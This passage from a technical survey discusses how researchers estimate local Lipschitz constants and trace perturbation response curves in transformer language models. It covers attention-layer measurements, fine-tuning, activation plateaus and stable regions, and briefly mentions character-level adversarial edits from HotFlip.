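The slope at any input in the region is a lower bound on the true constant, and a proof such as that of Castin and colleagues gives an upper bound. Only a large lower bound shows that a model is rough somewhere, because it comes with an input and a direction in which the output changes quickly. A large upper bound could also come from a loose proof about a smooth model. On most real text, Castin and colleagues found growth with length of roughly $n^{1/4}$, which is slower than their worst case allows.

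## Local Lipschitz constants measured in trained models

Researchers can compute how sharply a trained model's output changes at a given text, even though its exact Lipschitz constant is infeasible to compute. Some methods overestimate it and others underestimate it, so a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

### Estimators and their errors

The Jacobian of an attention layer that reads 100 tokens of 768 entries each has about 5.9 billion entries. Power iteration finds its spectral norm without writing it out. The method starts from a random vector $u$ of length 1 and repeats

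$$u \leftarrow \frac{J^\top J u}{\|J^\top J u\|_2}.$$

Automatic differentiation software computes $Ju$ and then $J^\top(Ju)$ without building $J$. Each round stretches $u$ most along the direction to which the layer is most sensitive, so that direction comes to dominate $u$, and $\|Ju\|_2$ approaches $\|J\|_2$.

Since $u$ has length 1, $\|Ju\|_2$ cannot exceed the spectral norm, so stopping early underestimates it. For the same method applied to a weight matrix, Luo and colleagues give an error proportional to $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$ after $T$ rounds, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two largest stretching factors. If $\sigma_2$ is 90% of $\sigma_1$, $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$ falls to 0.005 after 50 rounds. At 99% it is still 0.6, but the estimate is hardly worse, because a vector that mixes the two directions gives a value between $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_1$, which differ by only 1%.

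Power iteration on a ReLU network's weight matrices estimates their spectral norms, which are multiplied to give an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound is valid only if the iterations have converged. Power iteration on the Jacobian at one input estimates the Jacobian's spectral norm, which is a lower bound on the same constant. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on language models stored at very low numerical precision, states both bounds, using the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of inputs as the lower one.

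The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $J$. Random projections can estimate it with little computation. If $v$ has one independent standard normal entry per output, the average of $\|J^\top v\|_2^2$ over many draws approaches $\|J\|_F^2$. The Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm, and at most $\sqrt{r}$ times as large for a matrix of rank $r$. For a two-class classifier, it is too high by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and two backward passes give the exact Jacobian. For the attention layer above, the factor could reach 277. An average over only a few draws also has random error and can fall below the spectral norm. Because the Frobenius norm can overstate the slope at one input and leaves out all other inputs, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over a region.

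A simpler estimator needs no derivatives. It takes pairs of inputs, divides the distance between their outputs by the distance between the inputs, and reports the largest ratio. This ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for any set that contains the pairs. Nair found that the bound can be close for softmax alone. He ran 100 prompts from each of two question sets through GPT-2 and Qwen3, a newer text generator, and perturbed the attention scores before the softmax. On one of the sets, the ratio reached 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, just under the proven constant of ½. Nobody knows the true constant for a whole network, so nobody can tell whether a sampled ratio is close to it.

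CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, is meant to account for the steep points that a sample misses. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the method computes the gradient norm of a logit gap at random points in a ball around the input. Under extreme-value theory, the maximum of many such values can follow only three families of distributions, and one of them, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a distribution from that family and uses its upper end as the local constant.

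The fitted value can be above or below the true constant, so dividing a margin by it does not give a certified radius. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare steep regions in high dimensions. The embedded seven-token review has 5,376 input numbers. In a ball of radius 1 around it, the part more than 0.5 from the centre along one chosen direction has less than $10^{-300}$ of the volume. If the classifier is flat except for a steep step in that part, no sample of realistic size will contain a steep point, but an attacker who moves in that direction will reach the step.

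### Attention layers of BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constants of single attention layers on real text. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and the news collection AG News into non-overlapping token sequences, with ten sequences for every even length from 2 to 100. They ran each sequence through a model, recorded the vectors that arrived at one attention layer, and used power iteration to compute the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian at those vectors. The measured layers have all twelve heads, while the paper's theorems treat a single head.

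The models tested were a pretrained BERT, a version of BERT with masked attention, and GPT-2 with either random or pretrained weights. In both versions of BERT and in the random GPT-2, the local constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The text source and layer depth had little effect on this rate. At that rate, going from 2 tokens to 100 multiplies the constant by about 2.7, compared with 7.1 at the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{n}$.

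They also constructed inputs to test whether the worst-case rate can occur in these layers at all. Gradient ascent on the local constant worked poorly, so they used the arrangement from the proof of their lower bound. It takes an eigenvector $u$ of one head's matrix $A$, puts one token at $Ru$, and puts all the others at either $\tfrac{R}{2}u$ or $-Ru$, depending on the eigenvalues. The constant did grow like $\sqrt{n}$ on these inputs.

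For the two versions of BERT, $R$ was 15.5 and 21.5, roughly the mean size of tokens from real text. For the random GPT-2, $R$ was set to 100 because smaller values gave slower growth, although real text produces tokens of size 27.7. The constructed inputs are also sets of internal vectors, and the experiment does not show that any text produces them.

In the pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the local Lipschitz constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed limit $R$ on token size, because the size of the tokens entering GPT-2's attention layer changed with sequence length. The bound grows roughly with $R^2$, so tokens that are 20% larger can add a factor of 1.44 on top of the growth from $n$. Castin and colleagues attribute the change in token size to GPT-2's learned positional encoding, the vectors that represent each token's position.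 This is probably only part of the explanation, since BERT also learns its position vectors.

None of these models was a fine-tuned classifier. The measurements describe how all of a single layer's outputs respond when any of its input token vectors can change. A BERT classifier's logits depend only on the final vector of the opening [CLS] token, so their sensitivity may grow with text length at a different rate, or may not grow at all.

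### What fine-tuning does to the constant

*Scaling Makes It Possible* bounds the Lipschitz constant $L_f$ of a fine-tuned model with the general inequality $L_f \le L_o + L_g$, where $L_o$ is the constant of the pretrained model and $L_g$ is that of the difference between the two functions. Exchanging the two models in the same argument gives $L_f \ge L_o - L_g$. These bounds allow fine-tuning to either raise or lower the constant. Computing $L_g$ is also no easier than computing $L_f$ directly.

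Luo and colleagues summarise a 2025 theoretical analysis of how training changes the upper bound computed from layer norms. It covers feed-forward networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples. The analysis splits the change in each layer's spectral norm into a drift, a term from the noise in the gradients, and random fluctuation. The drift can be positive or negative, depending on whether the training steps point along the direction that the layer stretches most, while the noise term is never negative.

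A small example shows why noise raises the norm. The 2 × 2 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1. If each diagonal entry is raised or lowered by 0.1 on a separate coin toss, the average matrix is still the identity. But the spectral norm is the larger of the two entries, which is 1.1 in three cases out of four and 0.9 in the fourth, so it averages 1.05. In a deep network such increases multiply across layers, but they raise an upper bound, and the slopes at actual texts need not rise with it.

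*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement, but it examines linearity in the weights, meaning whether a fine-tuned model's outputs stay close to a linear extrapolation from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. This property is independent of linearity in the input. For example, $f_\theta(x) = \theta x^2$ is linear in $\theta$ but quadratic in $x$.

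Their theorems assume that the outputs are Lipschitz in the weights. To support this assumption, they computed ratios over pairs of inputs, but these measure how the outputs vary with the inputs, which is the property relevant to robustness. The main experiments use RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT with 125 million parameters, and LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. The appendix with the ratios does not name its model, which is presumably the same one. The task was CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not.

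They first recorded how far the trainable weights moved during ten epochs of fine-tuning. Then they increased the distance from $\theta_0$ from zero to that radius in ten steps, drew 100 random sets of weights at each distance, and took the largest input ratio for each set. The table gives the average and maximum over the 100 sets. In both runs, the trainable weights were in the key matrices ($K$ in the attention formula) of the listed layers.

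| Layers | Pairs of texts | Final radius | Ratio at $\theta_0$ | Average at final radius | Maximum at final radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 and 11 | 1,000 | 0.174 | 0.020724 | 0.020732 | 0.021081 |
| 0 and 11 | 100 | 0.189 | 0.014479 | 0.014491 | 0.014712 |

The average rose by less than 0.1% in both runs and the maximum by less than 2%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that sensitivity increases only mildly with distance from the original weights. This holds for random directions, but fine-tuning does not move in a random direction. Three adapted layers give 36,864 trainable weights, and a random step in that many dimensions typically has only 1/192 of its length along any given direction.

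A rough calculation suggests that the sampling could have missed a much larger rise in the ratio. The largest of 100 normally distributed changes is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, so a maximum rise of 1.7% suggests a standard deviation of 0.7%. If the ratio responds linearly to the weights over this range, moving the same distance in the steepest direction would raise it by about 192 × 0.7%, or 130%. The results are therefore compatible with the ratio either more than doubling or hardly changing during fine-tuning.

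The radius is also small. These runs adapted only key matrices and used a penalty that keeps the weights near $\theta_0$. In the main experiments, which mostly adapted other attention matrices, fine-tuning without the penalty moved the weights by 0.96 on CoLA and 2.52 on SST-2, a sentiment task.

The difference between the two rows at $\theta_0$ is larger than any change within a row. Both runs start from a pretrained model before fine-tuning, but one ratio is 43% higher (0.02 versus 0.014). The run with the higher ratio used ten times as many pairs, and a maximum over more pairs tends to be larger. A different random classification layer could also have contributed. The appendix does not specify how the distance between two texts was measured, so the absolute values are hard to relate to any change of wording.

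*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* compares ways of adapting Llama 3, a text generator, to the language-understanding tasks of the GLUE benchmark, and reports the Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian for each. One method, WILDA, trains the model on labels it produced itself when prompted with examples. It had notably lower norms than either ordinary fine-tuning with task prompts or prompting with examples alone. The paper rescales the norms to run from 0 to 1, so they rank the methods but don't give absolute slopes. The comparison also doesn't account for margins.

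Neither study measures the same classifier before and after fine-tuning, and neither compares Jacobian norms across model sizes. A before-and-after comparison would need some care because pretrained BERT has no class logits, and a new classification layer starts with small random weights, so the initial logits and their slopes are close to zero. Training usually enlarges both, so the safe radius could grow even as the Lipschitz constant rises.

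### Slopes and changes of finite size

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, point out that rescaling a model's inputs or parameters changes its Jacobian norm even when the function stays the same. For example, BERT normalises the sum of its word, position and segment embeddings right after the lookup, so multiplying all these embeddings by ten leaves the predictions practically unchanged. However, it makes the Jacobian norm with respect to the embeddings ten times smaller and the distance between any two word embeddings ten times larger. Comparing the norms of two models is therefore misleading unless their embeddings have a similar scale.

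Dai and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on scale. It divides the change in the log-probability of the predicted class by the distance that the model's output distribution moves. But like the Jacobian, it is a limit for vanishingly small perturbations, so it cannot describe the effect of larger ones.

Slopes measured on probabilities can hide a nearby change of class. Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap of 12, which falls by 100 per unit of distance in some direction. If the gap keeps falling at that rate, the prediction flips at a distance of 0.12. But the probability of the predicted class initially falls by only 0.0006 per unit, and extrapolating that slope would put the decision boundary about 800 units away.

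Slopes of the logit gap avoid this problem, but they still describe the gap only near the input. In the earlier example, with a slope of 2 and a curvature limit of 10, the linear prediction gave no useful guarantee at a distance of 0.4, which was also the example distance between two synonyms.

The exact change between two embedded texts $x$ and $x'$ of the same length depends on the slopes along the whole line between them:

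$$f(x') - f(x) = \int_0^1 J\big(x + t(x' - x)\big)\,(x' - x)\,dt.$$

The Jacobian at $x$ gives the classifier's local sensitivity only at $t = 0$, the start of the line from $x$ to $x'$. Its spectral norm is even less informative because it measures sensitivity only in the most sensitive direction, which is probably not the direction of $x'$. Averaging the Jacobian over many points on the line would recover the change in output, but running the classifier once on $x'$ gives the same answer with much less computation.

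## Experiments that enlarge a perturbation step by step

Running a model on a perturbed input gives the exact change in its output for that perturbation only. Repeating the run with larger and larger perturbations in the same direction gives a response curve, which shows whether the output changes in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

### Reading a response curve

The experimenter fixes an input $x$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, adds $\delta u$ to the input for increasing sizes $\delta$, and records the output change $\Delta(\delta) = \|f(x + \delta u) - f(x)\|$. If $\Delta(\delta) = c\,\delta^k$, then

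$$\log \Delta(\delta) = \log c + k \log \delta,$$

so the points lie on a straight line with slope $k$ on log-log axes. A slope of 1 means a proportional response. The invented numbers below show three typical shapes.

| Perturbation size | Proportional | Plateau, then jump | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
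| 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the plateau column, doubling the perturbation size from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the output change by 22.5, a log-log slope of 4.5. Doubling it again adds only 11%. In the saturation column, the slope falls from 0.8 at the top to 0.03 at the bottom.

The first three entries of the plateau column double each time. This stretch looks flat next to the jump on ordinary axes but has a slope of exactly 1 on log-log axes, so the same data can look like a plateau or a proportional response. Fitting one line to all five points gives a slope of 1.9, which doesn't match any part of the curve. A fitted exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of perturbation sizes used in the fit.

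Averaging over inputs can completely hide jumps. Suppose that, as the perturbation grows, the output for each input stays constant and then jumps once by 1, and that the jumps are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 1. The average output change at distance $t$ is then $t$, although no single input's output changes in proportion to $t$.

The slope also depends on how the change in output is measured. Several experiments on text generators use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero when the distributions are equal, so for any smooth model it starts out flat at zero perturbation. For small perturbations it grows with the square of the change in the logits. In the film-review example, with a logit gap of 4, lowering the gap by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.00009, and lowering it by 0.2 gives about 0.0004.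 A proportional response in the logits therefore has a log-log slope of 2 when measured by KL divergence.

### Proportional changes inside a text generator

The clearest evidence for proportionality comes from *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026). They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. They made small random changes to the embedding of a single token and measured how far these moved its hidden state, the vector that represents the token after each layer.

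The difference in the hidden state grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size followed a power law in the size of the initial perturbation, with an exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. At that exponent, a perturbation ten times as large moves the hidden state 9.84 times as far. This matches the linear scaling predicted by the product of the layers' Jacobians.

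Jaca and colleagues use "plateau" for the level stretch across layers, not for a flat response to growing perturbations. They repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter generator, and report qualitatively identical results.

The power law does not hold for very small initial perturbations. The model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1, where most activation values lie, are $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) apart. Rounding error kept the measured difference from shrinking below about this value. The log-log plot is flat there, so including points from this region in the fit would have lowered the exponent.

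In generation experiments, the generated text sets the upper limit on the size of the perturbation. Jaca and colleagues used perturbations of 0.00025 to 0.0005, small enough to leave the first generated token unchanged. In about 90% of cases, the original and perturbed runs produced identical tokens for a while, then diverged quickly after the first differing token. A classifier doesn't feed its output back into its input, so its outputs can't diverge in this way. But its predicted class is also discrete, so it can change suddenly even if the logits change in exact proportion to the perturbation.

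Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) provide weaker support in *Features that Make a Difference*, a paper on sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's activations into a small number of active components. To find out whether gradients could improve such a decomposition, they added random perturbations to activations in GPT-2 and compared the change in the model's prediction loss with the linear estimate $|\nabla \mathcal{L} \cdot \delta x|$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\delta x$ the perturbation. The change in loss generally correlated more strongly with this estimate than with the perturbation's length, especially in later layers and for small perturbations.

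Olmo and colleagues conclude that linear estimates are accurate at the scales they need. However, they measured a rank correlation, which only tests whether the estimates put the perturbations in the right order. If the estimates for three perturbations are 1, 2 and 4 and the true changes are 1, 4 and 16, the rank correlation is perfect even though the true changes are the squares of the estimates.

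They also found that perturbation length alone predicts the loss change poorly. Each perturbation had its own direction, and the effect varied with direction by up to three orders of magnitude. The loss could therefore change in exact proportion to length along each direction and still show almost no relation to length across all the perturbations, so this finding is not evidence against proportionality.

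### Plateaus and sudden jumps

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, ran the twelve-layer GPT-2 small on texts of ten tokens. They took the last token's activation as it entered the second layer, rotated it in a random direction while keeping its length constant, and ran the remaining layers. For activations from real text, the next-token prediction barely changed, as measured by KL divergence, until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector instead, much smaller rotations were enough to change the prediction.

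KL divergence always starts flat, so the contrast with random vectors is more informative than the flat start. Heimersheim and Mendel interpret the plateau as possible error correction, in which the model suppresses small disturbances. But they warn that the contrast may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally processes.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that activations at the same point in the network have a typical length of 56, and that a real activation is on average about 40 away from another one. The 40-degree rotation moves a vector of length 56 by $2 \times 56 \times \sin 20^\circ$, or 38. The plateau around a real activation can therefore extend, in a random direction, almost as far as the average distance to the activation of a different text.

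Giglemiani and colleagues increased perturbations in steps of 0.5 up to a distance of 50, and measured the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. They preferred this to KL divergence, which they found tends to hide the plateaus. When they moved towards another real activation, the output changed fastest at a distance of 20.6 on average, about halfway to the target. When they moved towards random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it changed fastest farther out, at 26.2.

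They describe the plateau as the linear part at the start of the curve, so the output does change there, but slowly. They also built artificial activations from components that a sparse autoencoder had found in real ones. The plateaus around these were less pronounced than around real activations, so the flatness seems to depend on more than having plausible components.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, and replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the last-layer output had moved from the original output, as a fraction of the distance at $\alpha = 1$. If the output moved in proportion to $\alpha$, plotting this fraction against $\alpha$ would give a straight line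 with slope 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a small text generator, the output changed almost linearly between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Between prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", it stayed almost constant, jumped partway along, and then stayed almost constant again. The gap between the logits of the two most likely next words followed a similar pattern, so the jump also appeared in the predictions. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activation space divides into stable regions, where the output changes little, separated by sharp boundaries.

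They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. The median curve was steeper in larger models and after more training, whereas randomly initialised OLMo models responded almost linearly. A steeper median could mean that more pairs have a boundary between them or that the boundaries are sharper. Two-dimensional slices through the activations of OLMo-7B show boundaries sharpening over training, and some also suggest that existing regions split.

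The link between stable regions and meaning is less certain. Among the Qwen2-0.5B pairs, those whose slope never exceeded 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and those whose slope exceeded 10 at some point ended in different ones. Janiak and colleagues treat this as evidence that similar texts share a region. But one of their low-slope pairs is "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except the last word. Jaca and colleagues note that first-layer vectors are still close to the raw token embeddings, so two prompts with the same last token probably start close together. The low slopes could then reflect the short distance between the prompts, since any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough line.

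Stable regions are also much larger than the pieces on which a network is close to linear. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, while the output typically crossed just one visible boundary. These gates resemble ReLU units, each of which can change the network's Jacobian when it switches from off to on. Evidently, many small changes in the Jacobian can leave the output almost unchanged.

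An attacker who can only edit text may be unable to reach such a boundary, because the vectors between two prompts may not correspond to any text.

### Sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that GPT-2 reacts sooner to perturbations towards another real activation than towards a random one. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because the comparison was flawed. A step from an activation $x$ towards another activation $y$ follows the direction $y - x$, so it removes part of $x$ as well as adding part of $y$.

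Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed $x$ from the direction by using the difference $y - z$ between two other activations. They perturbed GPT-2 small at layer 6 on about two million tokens. Directions computed from real activations had about the same effect as directions computed from vectors drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance, and both changed the predictions more than uniformly random directions did. The model is therefore more sensitive along the directions in which activations naturally vary, but the experiment no longer shows a special sensitivity to differences between real texts.

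Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the direction of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. The KL divergence typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose more linearly. These curves are averages over all the tokens, and they acknowledge that averages may oversimplify. The linear rise could reflect a gradual response to each input, or many sudden jumps at different distances.

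Unequal sensitivity is compatible with proportionality, since every matrix except a multiple of a rotation or reflection stretches some directions more than others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested whether a mixture of two directions has a weaker effect than either direction alone.

For each concept, they computed a candidate direction by averaging the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in that concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated the last-token activations of 30 short web texts in these directions at layer 2 and measured the Euclidean distance from the original activations at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the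 threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

They modelled the response to a perturbation $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\, |f_i^\top v|^p\Big),$$

where $f_i$ are the candidate directions, $w_i$ their weights and $F$ an unspecified function. If two directions are equally sensitive and break the plateau at angle $\alpha_1$, an even mixture breaks it at an angle $\alpha$ with $\sin\alpha = 2^{1/2 - 1/p} \sin\alpha_1$. With $p = 2$ the angles are the same, so only the total length of the perturbation matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured $p \approx 2.3$ for the concept directions in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and about 2 for random directions. The difference is modest, since at $p = 2.3$ the sine of the mixture's angle is only about 5% larger.

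The exponent $p$ describes how perturbations in different directions compare at one level of response, while $F$ determines the shape of the response curve along each direction. This makes $p$ different from the slope of a log-log response curve, though the two are easy to confuse. If $F$ takes the $p$-th root, for example, the response is exactly proportional to perturbation size along every line, for any $p$.

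Even a linear model can give $p$ above 2 for a particular pair of directions. If the two directions push the output in partly opposite ways, their effects partly cancel in the mixture, and it takes a larger rotation to reach the threshold. A cosine of about −0.09 between the two effects is enough to produce $p = 2.3$. The results for random directions make a general flaw in the method less likely, but they do not rule out such cancellation among the concept directions. The plateaus are stronger evidence that the response is not proportional over the whole range.

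Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, while Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their own results. The two experiments used different perturbations and measured the response at different layers, so they do not establish whether Gemma models lack the sharp boundaries seen in other models.

### Why both results can be true

A smooth step function reproduces both the proportional response and the plateau. Let $f(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-20(t - 0.5)})$, which rises from almost 0 at $t = 0$ to almost 1 at $t = 1$, with most of the rise near $t = 0.5$. The table gives the change from $f(0)$ at pairs of distances, where the second distance in each pair is twice the first.

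| Distances | Change at the shorter distance | Change at the longer distance | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.0000009 | 0.0000019 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.0024 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.0066 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The response is proportional to the step size below 0.002, but increasing the step to 0.5 reveals a plateau and a jump. Extending the initial slope to $t = 1$ predicts a change of 0.0009, about a thousand times too small. The curvature condition allows this error because it guarantees a good linear prediction only over short distances.

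The published results probably look so different mainly because the experiments cover different ranges of perturbation size. Jaca and colleagues kept the perturbations in their generation experiments below the size that changes the first generated token. In the plateau experiments, the perturbation often grows as large as the distance to a different text's activation, and the prediction changes along the way.

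Where the measurement is taken probably contributes as well. The exponent of 0.993 describes hidden states in the middle of the network, whereas the plateau experiments measure the output at or near the end. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose an early and a late layer because plateaus become more pronounced when there are more layers between the two. They cite *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025), which studies where in a model the plateaus arise. Janiak and colleagues likewise found a smoother curve in Qwen2-1.5B when they replaced the activation after layer 7 instead of layer 1, though the curve still had a clear jump.

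None of these studies follows a single model from the rounding limit to the edge of a stable region using the same direction and output measure throughout. The results are compatible, but it is still unknown how far the proportional range extends. If the plateaus are linear at the start, as Giglemiani and colleagues describe them, that range may cover a good part of the distance to the boundary. It may also end much earlier, as in the step function, whose log-log slope reaches 3 while the curve still looks flat.

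### An exact linear map for one input

A result in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) seems to suggest that language models are linear. For each input, Golden constructed a matrix that reproduces a text generator's output almost exactly, with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. The method worked on several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters.

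Golden obtained the matrix by freezing the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take for one input $x^*$. The attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the gates in the feed-forward blocks become constants. The remaining operations are linear, so multiplying the resulting matrix by $x^*$ gives the model's output.

Freezing the sigmoid in the Swish activation, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, preserves the output at the chosen input but not how the output changes nearby. At $x^* = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881, so freezing it gives the line $0.881x$, which matches the true output of 1.762. If the input rises to 2.1, the true output rises by 0.109, but the line rises by only 0.088, which is 19% too little. The ordinary derivative at 2, which is 1.091, predicts the rise correctly to three decimal places, but multiplying it by the input gives 2.18 instead of the true output.

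Normalisation gives a more extreme example. Doubling a token vector leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, with a slight difference due to the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The linear map holds the divisor fixed, so it predicts that the output doubles.

A matrix that reproduces a function's output at one input does not show that the function is linear in the usual sense, because such a matrix exists for any function. If a non-zero input $x^*$ has output $y^*$, the matrix $y^* x^{*\top} / \|x^*\|_2^2$ maps $x^*$ to $y^*$. Golden's matrix is more informative, because it comes from the model's own components and can help to interpret them. But as Golden notes, it holds only at $x^*$, not at nearby inputs, and each new input requires a new matrix. Its spectral norm is therefore not a local Lipschitz constant, and dividing a margin by it would not give a safe radius.

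### Caps that are not straight lines

A Lipschitz bound allows the output change to grow in a straight line with distance, which is often a poor description of how a function behaves over large distances. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, propose replacing the single number with a curve, the modulus of continuity:

$$\omega(f, t) = \sup_{d_X(x, x') \le t} d_Y(f(x), f(x')).$$

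The modulus of continuity $\omega(f, t)$ is the largest output change between any two inputs at most $t$ apart. Plotting it against $t$ shows how this change grows with distance, and the global Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $\omega(f, t)/t$ on the curve.

The function $\tanh(x)$ on the interval from −100 to 100 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which allows outputs to differ by up to 20 when inputs are 20 apart. Its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so its modulus of continuity, $2\tanh(t/2)$, never exceeds 2. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without bound near zero. Its modulus of continuity, $\sqrt{t}$, still guarantees that inputs at most 0.01 apart have outputs at most 0.1 apart.

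The modulus describes saturation well, but it cannot show a plateau followed by a jump. On a convex set of inputs, the midpoint between any two inputs is also an input, so doubling the distance can at most double the modulus, i.e. $\omega(f, 2t) \le 2\,\omega(f, t)$. For the flat-then-steep function from the first section, the modulus is $10t$ up to $t = 0.1$ and 1 after that, because the supremum comes from pairs on the steep part. Showing the plateau around a particular text would require fixing $x$ at that text and varying only $x'$.

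Dölz and colleagues estimate the curve from sampled inputs. For each input distance, they take the largest distance between the outputs of any two samples that are at most that far apart. This requires no access to the model's weights. For a one-layer network trained on Californian house prices, the curve gave a Lipschitz constant of 1.11, compared with an exact value of 1.12. They also compared the curves of networks with the curve of the full data set, including both training and test examples. A well-fitted network's curve closely followed the data's curve at larger distances, while an overfitted network's curve rose above it and an underfitted network's curve hardly varied. Their experiments used tables and images, not text.

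The estimate is a lower bound on the true curve. Dölz and colleagues prove that the error is at most $3\,\omega(f, r)$ if every possible input lies within $r/2$ of a sampled one. In the 5,376-dimensional embedding space of the seven-token review, meeting this condition for a ball of radius 1 with $r = 1$ takes at least $2^{5376}$ samples, or about $10^{1618}$. Pairs of different texts of the same length also give no information about perturbations smaller than the smallest distance between two token embeddings, because the texts are never closer than that.

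### Missing measurements on text classifiers

All the language models in these experiments are text generators, and none of the studies traces the response curve of a fine-tuned text classifier. Researchers report the accuracy of some classifiers as they add more noise to the embeddings, but accuracy changes only when predictions change, so it does not show whether the logits moved in proportion to the noise before a prediction changed.

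These results may not carry over directly to classifiers. The plateau experiments change the last token's activation and measure the output at that same position. In a BERT classifier, a substituted word changes an embedding elsewhere in the sentence, and the change reaches the opening marker only through attention. A generator also distinguishes between tens of thousands of possible next tokens, whereas a sentiment classifier may only have to separate two classes. Training OLMo to predict the next token sharpened its boundaries, but fine-tuning on labelled texts might sharpen boundaries, blur them or move them.

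A direct test would take fairly little compute. It would perturb the embeddings of a fine-tuned classifier along random directions, along the gradient, and towards the embeddings of actual substitute words. It would measure the change in the logit gap, which doesn't saturate as probabilities do or start flat as KL divergence does. Rounding would limit the smallest perturbations much less in 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit arithmetic, because numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 8,192 times closer together. The perturbations would have to reach at least the distance between two synonyms, 0.4 in the earlier example, and the curves would have to be reported for individual texts as well as on average.

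If the log-log slope stayed close to 1 up to that distance, the gradient at a text would predict the effect of a synonym swap fairly well. If the curve had a plateau and a jump before that distance, the gradient would make the classifier look much more robust than it is.

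## Experiments with real changes to the text

An experimenter can shrink a perturbation in embedding space until rounding error dominates, but the smallest possible edit to a text is replacing, inserting or deleting one character. Even that edit makes the embeddings jump from one table entry to another. In the earlier example, a synonym swap moves the embedding by 0.4 and an arbitrary swap by up to 1.5. A response curve for text therefore starts at one edit, which may already be too large for the output to change in proportion to the perturbation.

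A typo can split one BERT token into several, so a single wrong letter may change the model's input more than replacing the whole word would.

A small edit can also cause a large change in the word vectors of models that read characters directly. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) studied a news classifier that computes each word's vector from its characters. After they changed "past" to "pas!t", the words nearest to the new vector were "pasturing", "pasture", "pastor" and "Task". They chose examples in which the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so the examples show that large changes happen but not how often.

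One such edit can change the predicted class. The classifier labelled a story about the South African township of Soweto as world news with 57% probability. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the classifier gave science and technology a 95% probability. The gap between the logits for these two classes must have changed by at least 3.2.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

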